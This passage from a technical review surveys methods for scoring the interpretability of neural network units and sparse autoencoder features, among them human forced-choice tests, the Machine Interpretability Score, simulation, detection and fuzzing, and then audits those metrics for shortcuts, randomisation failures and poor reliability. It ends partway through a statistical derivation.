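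Recent work on language models has not adopted much of this. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews explanations in the form of short sentences that one language model writes about the units or features of another.

They call human judgement essential for validating automated metrics, because the descriptions are ultimately for people. They also report that human judgement is used less in this line of research than in neighbouring ones. They suggest this is because it is hard and expensive to say what a unit with several unrelated meanings does, and because the field has mostly written its explanations for experts debugging models.

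Feldhus and Kopf find that researchers who use human raters most often show them inputs that strongly activate a feature and ask whether the description is correct and plausible. The raters see the same kind of evidence that the description came from, so a description that fits only the top examples from one dataset will pass. A few studies go further. In one by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which Feldhus and Kopf mention, participants judged whether a feature's effect on the model's output matched its description. This is closer to the causal test that the critics want, and a person still makes the comparison.

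Other papers use human judgements to check a formula before relying on it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes computed measures of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme, how many distinct meanings they contain and how similar two concepts are. It includes user studies that compare these measures with human perception. Such studies can show whether a formula matches people's judgements of what the examples have in common, but not whether the examples represent what the unit does, because participants have no more information about that than the formula uses.

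## Can a machine stand in for the person judging interpretability?

Collecting the crowd workers' answers about 767 units cost at least $12,000, and many image classifiers have more units than that in a single layer. Researchers have therefore built programs that take the participant's place in the forced-choice test. The basic idea is to choose whichever of the two query images looks more like the images that strongly activate the unit.

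### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). They use DreamSim, a perceptual metric, to express the similarity $f$ of two images as a number between −1 and 1. Each task has the same parts as the human test: nine strongly activating references ($E^+$), nine weakly activating ones ($E^-$) and one query image of each kind ($q^+$ and $q^-$). The program first averages a query's similarity to each set of references:

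$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

It then calculates how much more the query resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The program makes the right choice if $\Delta$ is larger for $q^+$ than for $q^-$. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns the gap between them into a probability of choosing correctly, and the MIS is the average probability over 20 tasks with different images:

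$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{0.16}\right), \qquad \text{MIS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i$$

Zimmermann and colleagues used 5% of the units that people had tested to choose the constant 0.16, so that the scores covered roughly the same range as people's. The paper prints the constant as a multiplier, which would prevent any score from exceeding two thirds, but it reports scores of 0.99. Dividing by the constant gives the right range.

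Here is one task with invented similarities.

| Query image | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Weakly activating | 0.28 | 0.34 | −0.06 |

The gap is $0.22 - (-0.06) = 0.28$, so $p = \sigma(0.28/0.16) = \sigma(1.75)$, or about 0.85. If the unit's top images had little in common, the two values of $\Delta$ might be 0.04 and 0.01. The program would still choose correctly, but $p$ would be only 0.55, hardly better than a guess.

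Zimmermann and colleagues tested the score against the crowd workers' accuracy in the 2023 study. The correlation was 0.98 across networks, after averaging over each network's units, and 0.80 across single units, where the estimated noise ceiling was 0.82. Since they fitted only one constant to human data, the agreement can't come from tuning. But a score this close to the ceiling is hard to improve, because they would need more human answers to tell whether a new version was better.

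The correlation across single units is stronger evidence than the one across networks, even though the latter is higher, at 0.98. Participants scored about 80% for every network in the standard test, which leaves few differences for a metric to predict. The network comparison covers 14 conditions because the 2023 study used several settings for two of its nine networks, and much of the spread probably comes from those settings. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, an older perceptual metric, the correlation across networks stayed at 0.98, but the one across single units fell to about 0.50. So a high correlation between averages doesn't show that a metric can judge any particular unit.

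LPIPS had already done poorly in a forerunner of the MIS. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program choose the query image with the highest LPIPS similarity to any of the nine strongly activating references. They then compared its choices with those of the crowd workers for the network ResNet-50. The program matched the workers well only in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Early layers tend to respond to colours and textures, which LPIPS probably captures better than the objects that matter in later layers.

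Zimmermann and colleagues then used the MIS to predict results for units that nobody had tested. In each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged about 0.6. They tested 236 new participants on these units. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, and their accuracy on randomly chosen units fell in between. The correlation across the new units was 0.85. Choosing only extreme units tends to raise a correlation, so this figure doesn't mean the score worked better than before, but the order of the three groups is convincing.

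### What the score made possible

Computing the MIS for every unit in a network takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues computed it for more than 70 million units from 835 image classifiers, and estimated that having people do the same work would cost over a billion dollars. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet, an old network, scored highest.

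Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation between accuracy and average MIS of −0.5 to −0.6. The 2023 study with people found no such relation, but a correlation of that size is easy to miss with nine networks. The same pattern appeared during the training of a single network, a ResNet-50. Its average MIS rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, which makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to interpret.

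This explanation is plausible, but the units of better classifiers may also respond to more abstract concepts. Their top images might then look less alike, which would lower the MIS even if people could still see what the images had in common. People have tested only a handful of the 835 networks, so nobody knows how much of the result this explains.

The score also makes it easy to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In one layer of GoogLeNet, where the original units already scored 0.91, SAE features did about as well. In a less readable layer of ResNet-50, they raised the average from 0.85 to as much as 0.92. The average for SAE features in that layer rose from 0.89 to 0.92 as the typical number of active features fell from 233 to 41. This is some support for using sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, although the gain is small and comes from one layer.

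### Predicting activity from a description

Explanations of language models are usually sentences, so they can't be tested by comparing pictures. The standard method is instead to give a model the sentence and check whether it can predict when the unit will be active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). It uses three models, which are an explainer, a simulator and the subject whose units need explaining. According to Atkinson and Feucht's lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the subject was GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, and the much larger GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

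The researchers run the subject on 50,000 pieces of text and pick the 20 that activate a unit most strongly. The explainer receives these texts divided into tokens (words or parts of words), along with the unit's activation at each token, and writes a short description. The simulator receives only the description and some text, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

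Suppose the description is "words for colours" and the text is "The red car passed a blue van". The simulator predicts 10 at "red" and "blue" and 0 at the other five words. If the unit's real activations are 8 at "red", 9 at "blue" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is almost 1. If the unit responds only to "red", the description is too broad, but the correlation is still 0.65.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. It replaces the unit's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject is running, and measures how much this changes the subject's predictions of the next token. In the formula, $m(x)$ is the subject's normal output for text $x$, $m_s(x)$ is its output with simulated activations, and $m_\mu(x)$ is its output when the unit is held at its average value:

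$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}(m_s(x), m(x))\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}(m_\mu(x), m(x))\right]}$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the constant average. Atkinson and Feucht report that this score took too much computation for routine use, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This check matters because a simulator might be able to use a description that people would find meaningless.

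Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 units in the subject model, and only a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by people. A low score is hard to interpret because the explanation may be bad, the simulator may have failed to use it, or the unit may respond to several unrelated things that no short sentence can cover.

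*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons (2024)* later applied simulation to image classifiers instead of language models. Its simulator was SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture. The paper found that existing explanations of image units did poorly on this test too.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. It may also be unnecessarily detailed for SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that an explanation of such a feature should work mainly as a classifier that separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

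In detection, a scorer model is given an explanation of a feature and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes an early version. The researchers rank a feature's activating passages by strength, divide them into ten equal groups, take five from each, and add 20 random passages that don't activate the feature. Since the sample includes weak activations, an explanation that fits only the strongest examples will miss some passages.

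A scorer that called every passage active would be right on 50 of 70 passages, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore uses balanced accuracy, on which this scorer gets 50%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports the AUC instead. It finds that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores.

Detection doesn't show whether the explanation picks out the right words. Fuzzing tests this by marking certain tokens in each passage and asking the scorer whether the marks are in the right place. In EleutherAI's version, 50 activating passages have marks around the tokens that activate the feature, and 20 have marks around randomly chosen tokens that don't.

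Using both fuzzing and detection can show what is wrong with an explanation. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad. It should do well on fuzzing, because the scorer will look for marks around "stop", but worse on detection if some inactive passages also contain the word. "Stop after don't" is too narrow, because it misses passages with "won't". Random passages seldom contain "stop", so detection often fails to catch an explanation that is too broad. EleutherAI suggests taking inactive passages from similar features instead.

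Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The raters marked from 1 to 4 how well an explanation fitted each passage. The table also includes embedding scoring, which uses a small model to convert the explanation and the passages into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The costs are for 100 passages per feature, and those for the first three methods assume that Llama 70B, an open-weight model, does the scoring.

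| Method | What the model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out activating passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marks are right | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Compares explanation and passage | about $50 | 0.32 |

Detection and fuzzing agreed with people about as well as simulation did, at less than a fifth of the cost. Fuzzing's lead may be due to chance, because the comparison used only 81 explanations. It may also be due to the rating scale, where the highest rating was for an explanation that described the activation of the tokens, which is close to what fuzzing measures.

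A more direct check is to have people do the scorer's job. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, gave three people the explanations of 30 features and asked each person to make 450 predictions of whether the feature would be active. GPT-5-mini made the same prediction 97.3% of the time. That figure is less impressive if the features were plainly inactive in most of the passages, as with the judge that always answers "harmless". The scores based on the people's predictions and those based on the model's correlated at 0.74, which is a better guide to how well the model can replace people. The study shows that people and the model use explanations in similar ways, but not that the explanations are complete.

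### Testing what a feature does

All these methods measure when a feature is active and ignore what it does to the model's output, which can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition, but that made the model write about war when amplified. These facts together, but not separately, suggest that the feature stands for war in a commercial sense, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

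*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. It also treated each explanation as a claim about cause and effect. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, it showed that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

Output-based scoring tests an explanation against a feature's causal effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the model an open-ended prompt such as "I think" and let it continue while they hold one feature at a high value. They repeat this with two other features chosen at random. A judge reads the description and the three sets of texts, then picks the set that came from the described feature, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers match the interventions by how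 much they change the model's next-token probabilities, so that a feature doesn't stand out simply because they amplified it more.

An input test complements the output test. A model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. Descriptions written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, while descriptions written from the tokens that a feature makes more likely did better on the output test. For one group of SAE features, the judge in the output test picked the right set 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts and about 55% with those based on tokens. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

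Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure the size of the effect instead. They multiply the feature's activation by various factors, let the model write, and have another model record the share of texts that contain the described concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

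For example, if 5% of texts mention war with the feature off and 43% do at the best setting, the score is $0.38/0.95 = 0.40$.

FADE also includes three scores for the input side. Clarity is high if a model can use the description to write text that activates the feature, responsiveness is high if strongly activating text usually contains the concept, and purity is high if other concepts rarely activate the feature strongly. Separate scores help locate a fault. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because sentences about belts did not activate the feature, while responsiveness and purity were high. Puri and colleagues also found many features with high simulation scores but low purity, so the correlation had not shown that these features responded to other things as well.

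Paulo and colleagues use yet another measure, intervention scoring. A scorer model reads text that the subject wrote during the intervention, and text that it wrote normally, and calculates how probable the explanation $z$ is after each:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A positive $S$ means that the intervention made the explanation easier to guess. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, and some features with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. One of them made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fitted the text that activated it. A low score for predicting a feature's activity therefore does not mean that people can't understand the feature.

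There is less evidence about whether output-based scores match human judgement. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an AI agent that interprets and scores the two sides of a feature together. Two people rated the plausibility of its interpretations for 40 features. When a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass, the agent's score agreed with one rater on 38 features and with the other on 37. This high agreement concerns the plausibility of the interpretations, not their faithfulness.

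### Using judgements that people have already made

Researchers can reuse labels that people have already written instead of having a model imitate a person. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs that people have labelled in detail. The CUB collection records 312 attributes of birds, such as the colour of a wing or the pattern on a belly, and COCO lists the objects in everyday scenes. If an SAE feature is active on exactly the photographs of birds with striped bellies, it matches a concept that people use.

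They measure the match with the $F_1$ score, which combines the feature's precision and recall as a detector of the attribute:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

SAEs often split one concept among several features. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. One feature is active on 45 of them and on 5 photographs without a striped belly, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.60. A second feature is active on 35 of the other 55 and on 5 more photographs without a striped belly. If we count the concept as present whenever either feature is active, the pair finds 80 of the 100 with 10 false alarms, and $F_1$ rises to 0.84.

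Klotz and colleagues build such groups automatically with a procedure called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the photographs that this feature covers, and looks for the feature that best matches the attribute in the remaining photographs. It stops when another feature would not improve $F_1$ or, in the main experiments, after three features. A larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

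A match can still be misleading. If the birds with striped bellies were usually photographed in reeds, a feature for reeds would match the striped-belly attribute quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an image-editing model changed a plain breast to a spotted one and kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. For COCO, it removed one kind of object from the scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

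For each pair, they record whether the features matched to the new attribute switch on (+1), switch off (−1) or stay the same (0), and do likewise for the features matched to the old attribute. With $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ as the averages over all pairs, the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose 100 image pairs change plain to spotted. The "spotted" features switch on in 40 and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.35$. The "plain" features switch off in 30 and on in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.25$. The TAPAScore is then 0.60. A feature for reeds would contribute nothing, because the reeds are the same in both images.

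The second test was necessary because the two measures disagreed. For TopK SAEs, a common type, trained on the bird photographs, the match with annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the SAEs trained on COCO, the two measures were almost uncorrelated when groups of features were used, and negatively correlated when each concept was matched to a single feature. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both measures, and find that dictionaries of moderate size offer the best compromise.

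Both measures also dropped clearly when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAE, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero. An existing score, based on how similar a feature's top images are, barely changed.

The annotations can be reused without further work, but they limit what the method can find. A feature that responds to a bird's posture would get no credit if posture was not on the list, even if anyone who saw its top images would recognise the pattern at once. A low score can therefore mean that the features are hard to understand, or only that the annotations don't cover what the features respond to.

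## How far can automated interpretability scores be trusted?

Paulo and colleagues found that automated scores from simulation, detection and fuzzing all had rank correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 with people's ratings. With correlations of that size, an explanation can still score well for reasons unrelated to its quality. Since 2025, several researchers have audited the scores for such reasons.

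### Scoring well without the explanation

In fuzzing, a model reads an explanation and judges whether it fits the marked tokens in a passage. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a rule that ignores the explanation could do as well. The 1,001 runs it used covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores for SAE features. The AI scorers had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969.

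The number of marked tokens reveals whether a passage activates the feature because the software that builds the test marks active and inactive passages differently. In an activating passage, it marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. An inactive passage has no such tokens, so the software marks arbitrary ones, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens, which the software doesn't mark in activating passages. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In one run, every inactive passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so counting marks gave the right answer for all 25 passages.

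Chen gave the rule an advantage over the AI scorers by supplying the fixed number. A version that uses only the marks visible in a run reached 0.905 on the same features. On 500 new features it reached 0.902, against 0.844 for the AI scorers. On 27 runs for Gemma, a newer model, this version's lead was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a copy of the scoring software. The copy reproduced the order of the items in all 2,030 stored runs, so a serious error in the marks is unlikely.

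Other test sets have similar faults. EleutherAI's current software marks the same position in every inactive passage but in only 4.3% of activating ones, so a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978. OpenAI's simulation tests mix a neuron's strongest passages with random ones. A simulator that predicted each passage's true average activation at every token would have a correlation of 0.288 with the real activations, even though it gives the same prediction for every word in a passage. That is higher than the 0.160 scored by GPT-4's simulator.

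None of this proves that the AI scorers took the shortcut. To test whether they did, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that inactive passages had the same patterns of marks as activating ones. The counting rule then did no better than chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. The results for the other original scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, are less reassuring. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if the central token had no mark. Gemini may have been using the position of the marks, or such passages may be harder. Chen could not rerun the test because Google had retired the model.

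A more direct check is to give the scorer the explanation of a different feature. Chen did this for simulation, using passages cut at random points so that a token's position gave no clue to the answer. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanation and 0.013 when given another feature's. So a score can depend on the explanation when the test items don't contain such clues.

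Chen concludes that the levels of published scores are suspect, but that nobody has shown the published rankings of features or SAEs to be wrong. The evidence on rankings is thin, though. Jev's scores ranked 49 features similarly on the flawed passages and the clean ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But when Chen planted a position cue for half of the features, the test for damage to the ranking failed to detect it in all 200 attempts, so it would probably have missed real damage too. Chen could recheck only one pair of SAEs with a published difference in fuzzing scores. The published difference was 0.03, and removing the cues changed it by only 0.004.

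### Random networks and random features

A score can depend on the explanation and still not show that a feature matters to the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the randomisation check that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had introduced for heatmaps. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random parameters. They then explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations with fuzzing.

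For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer. A control gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that the same word was represented differently each time, and scores fell almost to chance.

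The likely reason is that a random network still responds to the same word in roughly the same way each time. An SAE can then find a feature for the word "stop", a model can describe it correctly, and the description will predict its activity very well. Heap and colleagues looked for this pattern by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest passages, the spread is the entropy

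$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if features became more abstract. It stayed lower in the random networks. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, since it was also high in the control, where the features meant nothing.

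The fuzzing scores for random networks therefore correctly showed that the features had accurate descriptions. But a high score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score does not show whether SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, not that they find nothing more.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. One version fixed the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at random values. A softer version let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. Another version fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, at random values.

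Their main claim is that such SAEs match fully trained ones. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as the language of a text. On causal editing, where researchers use features to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French, the scores were 0.73 against 0.72.

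These figures make the random SAEs look better than they are, because they come from different versions. The probing figure comes from the fully fixed decoder, which scored only about 0.55 on editing, while the editing figure comes from the softer version. The softer version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction the SAE has learned, whereas two random directions in this network would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68. So movement away from the random starting directions explains part of the result but probably not all of it.

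A fixed decoder is also a weak test of automated interpretability, because the score depends only on when features are active. Chanin (2026) showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each feature had the direction of another. The score stayed at 0.790. With a random encoder, it dropped to 0.694. Similarly, in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, only about 30% of the features with a random encoder scored above 0.7. Trained SAEs therefore do beat random ones when the randomness changes which inputs activate the features. But 0.694 is still a high score for untrained features, and a reader who saw it alone might take it for a modest success.

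### How well scores repeat

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examined whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change a detail of the scoring pipeline that ought not to matter much. It used two language models, about 250 features in most experiments, and four kinds of score. The authors changed one thing at a time, such as the random draw of passages or the model that writes the explanations. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

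$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance from lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across repeats. An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score on every repeat, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M, the smaller model.

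| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that writes explanations | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A feature's score can change with the text collection for a good reason, since the feature may have a clear meaning in computer code and none in an encyclopedia. There is no such reason for it to change with a new random draw from the same collection. Detection scores had an ICC of 0.18 across draws, so researchers would have to average them over about 14 draws to raise the reliability to 0.75. For simulation, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. The paper fairly calls fuzzing unreliable under every change, although fuzzing scores were more stable across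 new draws than the other scores were. The main weakness of fuzzing is that its scores change when an explanation is reworded but keeps the same meaning.

Changes to the pipeline together accounted for more of the variance than differences between SAE designs did. For simulation on the smaller model, the draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The paper compared only three designs per model, all serious attempts to do the same job, and a wider range would have given design a larger share. But researchers who propose a new SAE usually compare it with similar ones, so the narrow range is realistic.

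Average scores vary much less than the scores of individual features. SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, averages its automated interpretability score over 1,000 features. Chanin ran this test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. This is what we would expect if single scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.13, since the average of 1,000 would then vary by about $0.13/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.004. The scores are therefore far better suited to comparing whole SAEs than to selecting individual features.

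Chanin also worked out how far apart two SAEs must be before one run of each can separate them. With a standard deviation $s$ estimated from five runs, the threshold at the usual 95% level is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

which is 0.016 for automated interpretability. Published differences are often smaller. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, compared five SAE designs, four of which scored between 0.912 and 0.924. They averaged over 128 features, so the threshold would be nearer 0.044 if single scores vary as much as in SAEBench. They write in their results that the new method does not significantly affect interpretability, which fits these numbers, but in the abstract they say that it enhances interpretability, which these scores cannot show.

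### Do better SAEs get better scores?

A score can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore followed SAEs through training, reasoning that a sound measure of quality should not fall steadily as an SAE learns. One set contained four SAEs chosen to differ greatly, which Chanin tested at 28 points during training. Another contained four close variants of one design, each trained from three random seeds.

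Two of SAEBench's metrics fell as SAEs trained. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features most closely tied to gender. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one profession harms the classifier for that profession without harming the others. With 500 features switched off, both metrics gave SAEs higher scores early in training, before they had learned much. At the standard setting of 10 features, Spurious Correlation Removal still fell for two of the four SAEs.

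Most of the other metrics could not separate the close variants. Chanin tested 34 measures, counting different settings of the same metric, and only seven detected differences between the variants that were larger than the noise. Automated interpretability was not one of the seven. Four of them measure how well the SAE reconstructs the network's activity, which training optimises directly. The other three were one part of the causal editing test and two settings of sae-probes, a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. For several metrics, a different variant scored best under each of the three training seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have got a result that depended mostly on the seed.

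Chanin used synthetic data to compare scores with the truth. A program generated activity from 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies like those one might expect in language. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this activity and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. The table shows the rank correlation between this match and each metric, along with the results of the five repeated runs on a real SAE. Brackets show how many features the test uses or switches off.

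| Metric | Mean and standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (1) | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.004 | no separate test |
| Ordinary probing (1) | 0.722 ± 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 ± 0.004 | 0.016 | no test possible |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (10) | 0.174 ± 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (500) | 0.351 ± 0.022 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
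| Targeted Probe Perturbation (10) | 0.025 ± 0.010 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (500) | 0.345 ± 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Probing scores tracked how well the SAEs matched the true features reasonably well, and Chanin names sae-probes as the most reliable metric overall. Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even though the metric looks acceptable at its standard setting. Targeted Probe Perturbation's correlation of 0.60 with the true match is also misleading, because the correlation was even higher, at 0.71, when the test concerned features that the SAEs were too small to contain. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

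The check on synthetic data could not include automated interpretability, because a synthetic feature is only a direction and has no text for a model to describe. No other check could show directly whether SAEs closer to the true features get higher automated interpretability scores. Even for the other metrics, the check assumes that real networks store information as the synthetic data do, in sums of a few directions at a time.

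Tests on synthetic data have also shown that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues trained four SAE designs on activity made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

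### How much human evidence is behind the scores?

There is no known truth to check automated scores against, so support for them comes mainly from studies in which people do the same task or rate the results. Many of these studies are tiny. In *From Input to Output*, two people rated only 40 features, and their ratings agreed with the AI agent's score on 38 and 37 of them. The 95% confidence interval for 38 out of 40 runs from 83% to 99%. A second AI judge, which scored a larger set of features, agreed with the agent on only 80% of the same kind of decision. People may really agree with the agent more than another AI does, but the 40 features may also have been easier than most.

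How researchers choose the features can matter more than how many they test. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an SAE for a system that searches medical texts. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 neurons, drawn from the 60 with the highest automated scores, and predicted whether each neuron would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages and correlated with the truth at 0.81. The study shows that experts can use the descriptions that worked best for a model, but it doesn't show whether low-scoring descriptions are worse, because the experts never saw any. Across a broader selection of neurons, the model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the truth, on texts from the collection used for training. Bouchacourt and Brison call the human study small.

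Jin and colleagues report a 97.3% match rate between people and GPT-5-mini, but an average correlation of only 0.74. The match rate compares individual predictions, of which each annotator made 450 (15 for each of 30 features). The correlation compares the features' scores, and a feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that were right. The correlations for the three annotators were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86.

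Both numbers can be true because most features had similar scores. A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. Each one moves a feature's score by 1/15, or 0.067. If the disagreements fall at random over 30 features, the difference $D$ between a person's score and the model's has a variance of about $(12/30) \times (1/15)^2 = 0.0018$. When both sets of scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation is

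$$r = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{2\sigma^2}$$

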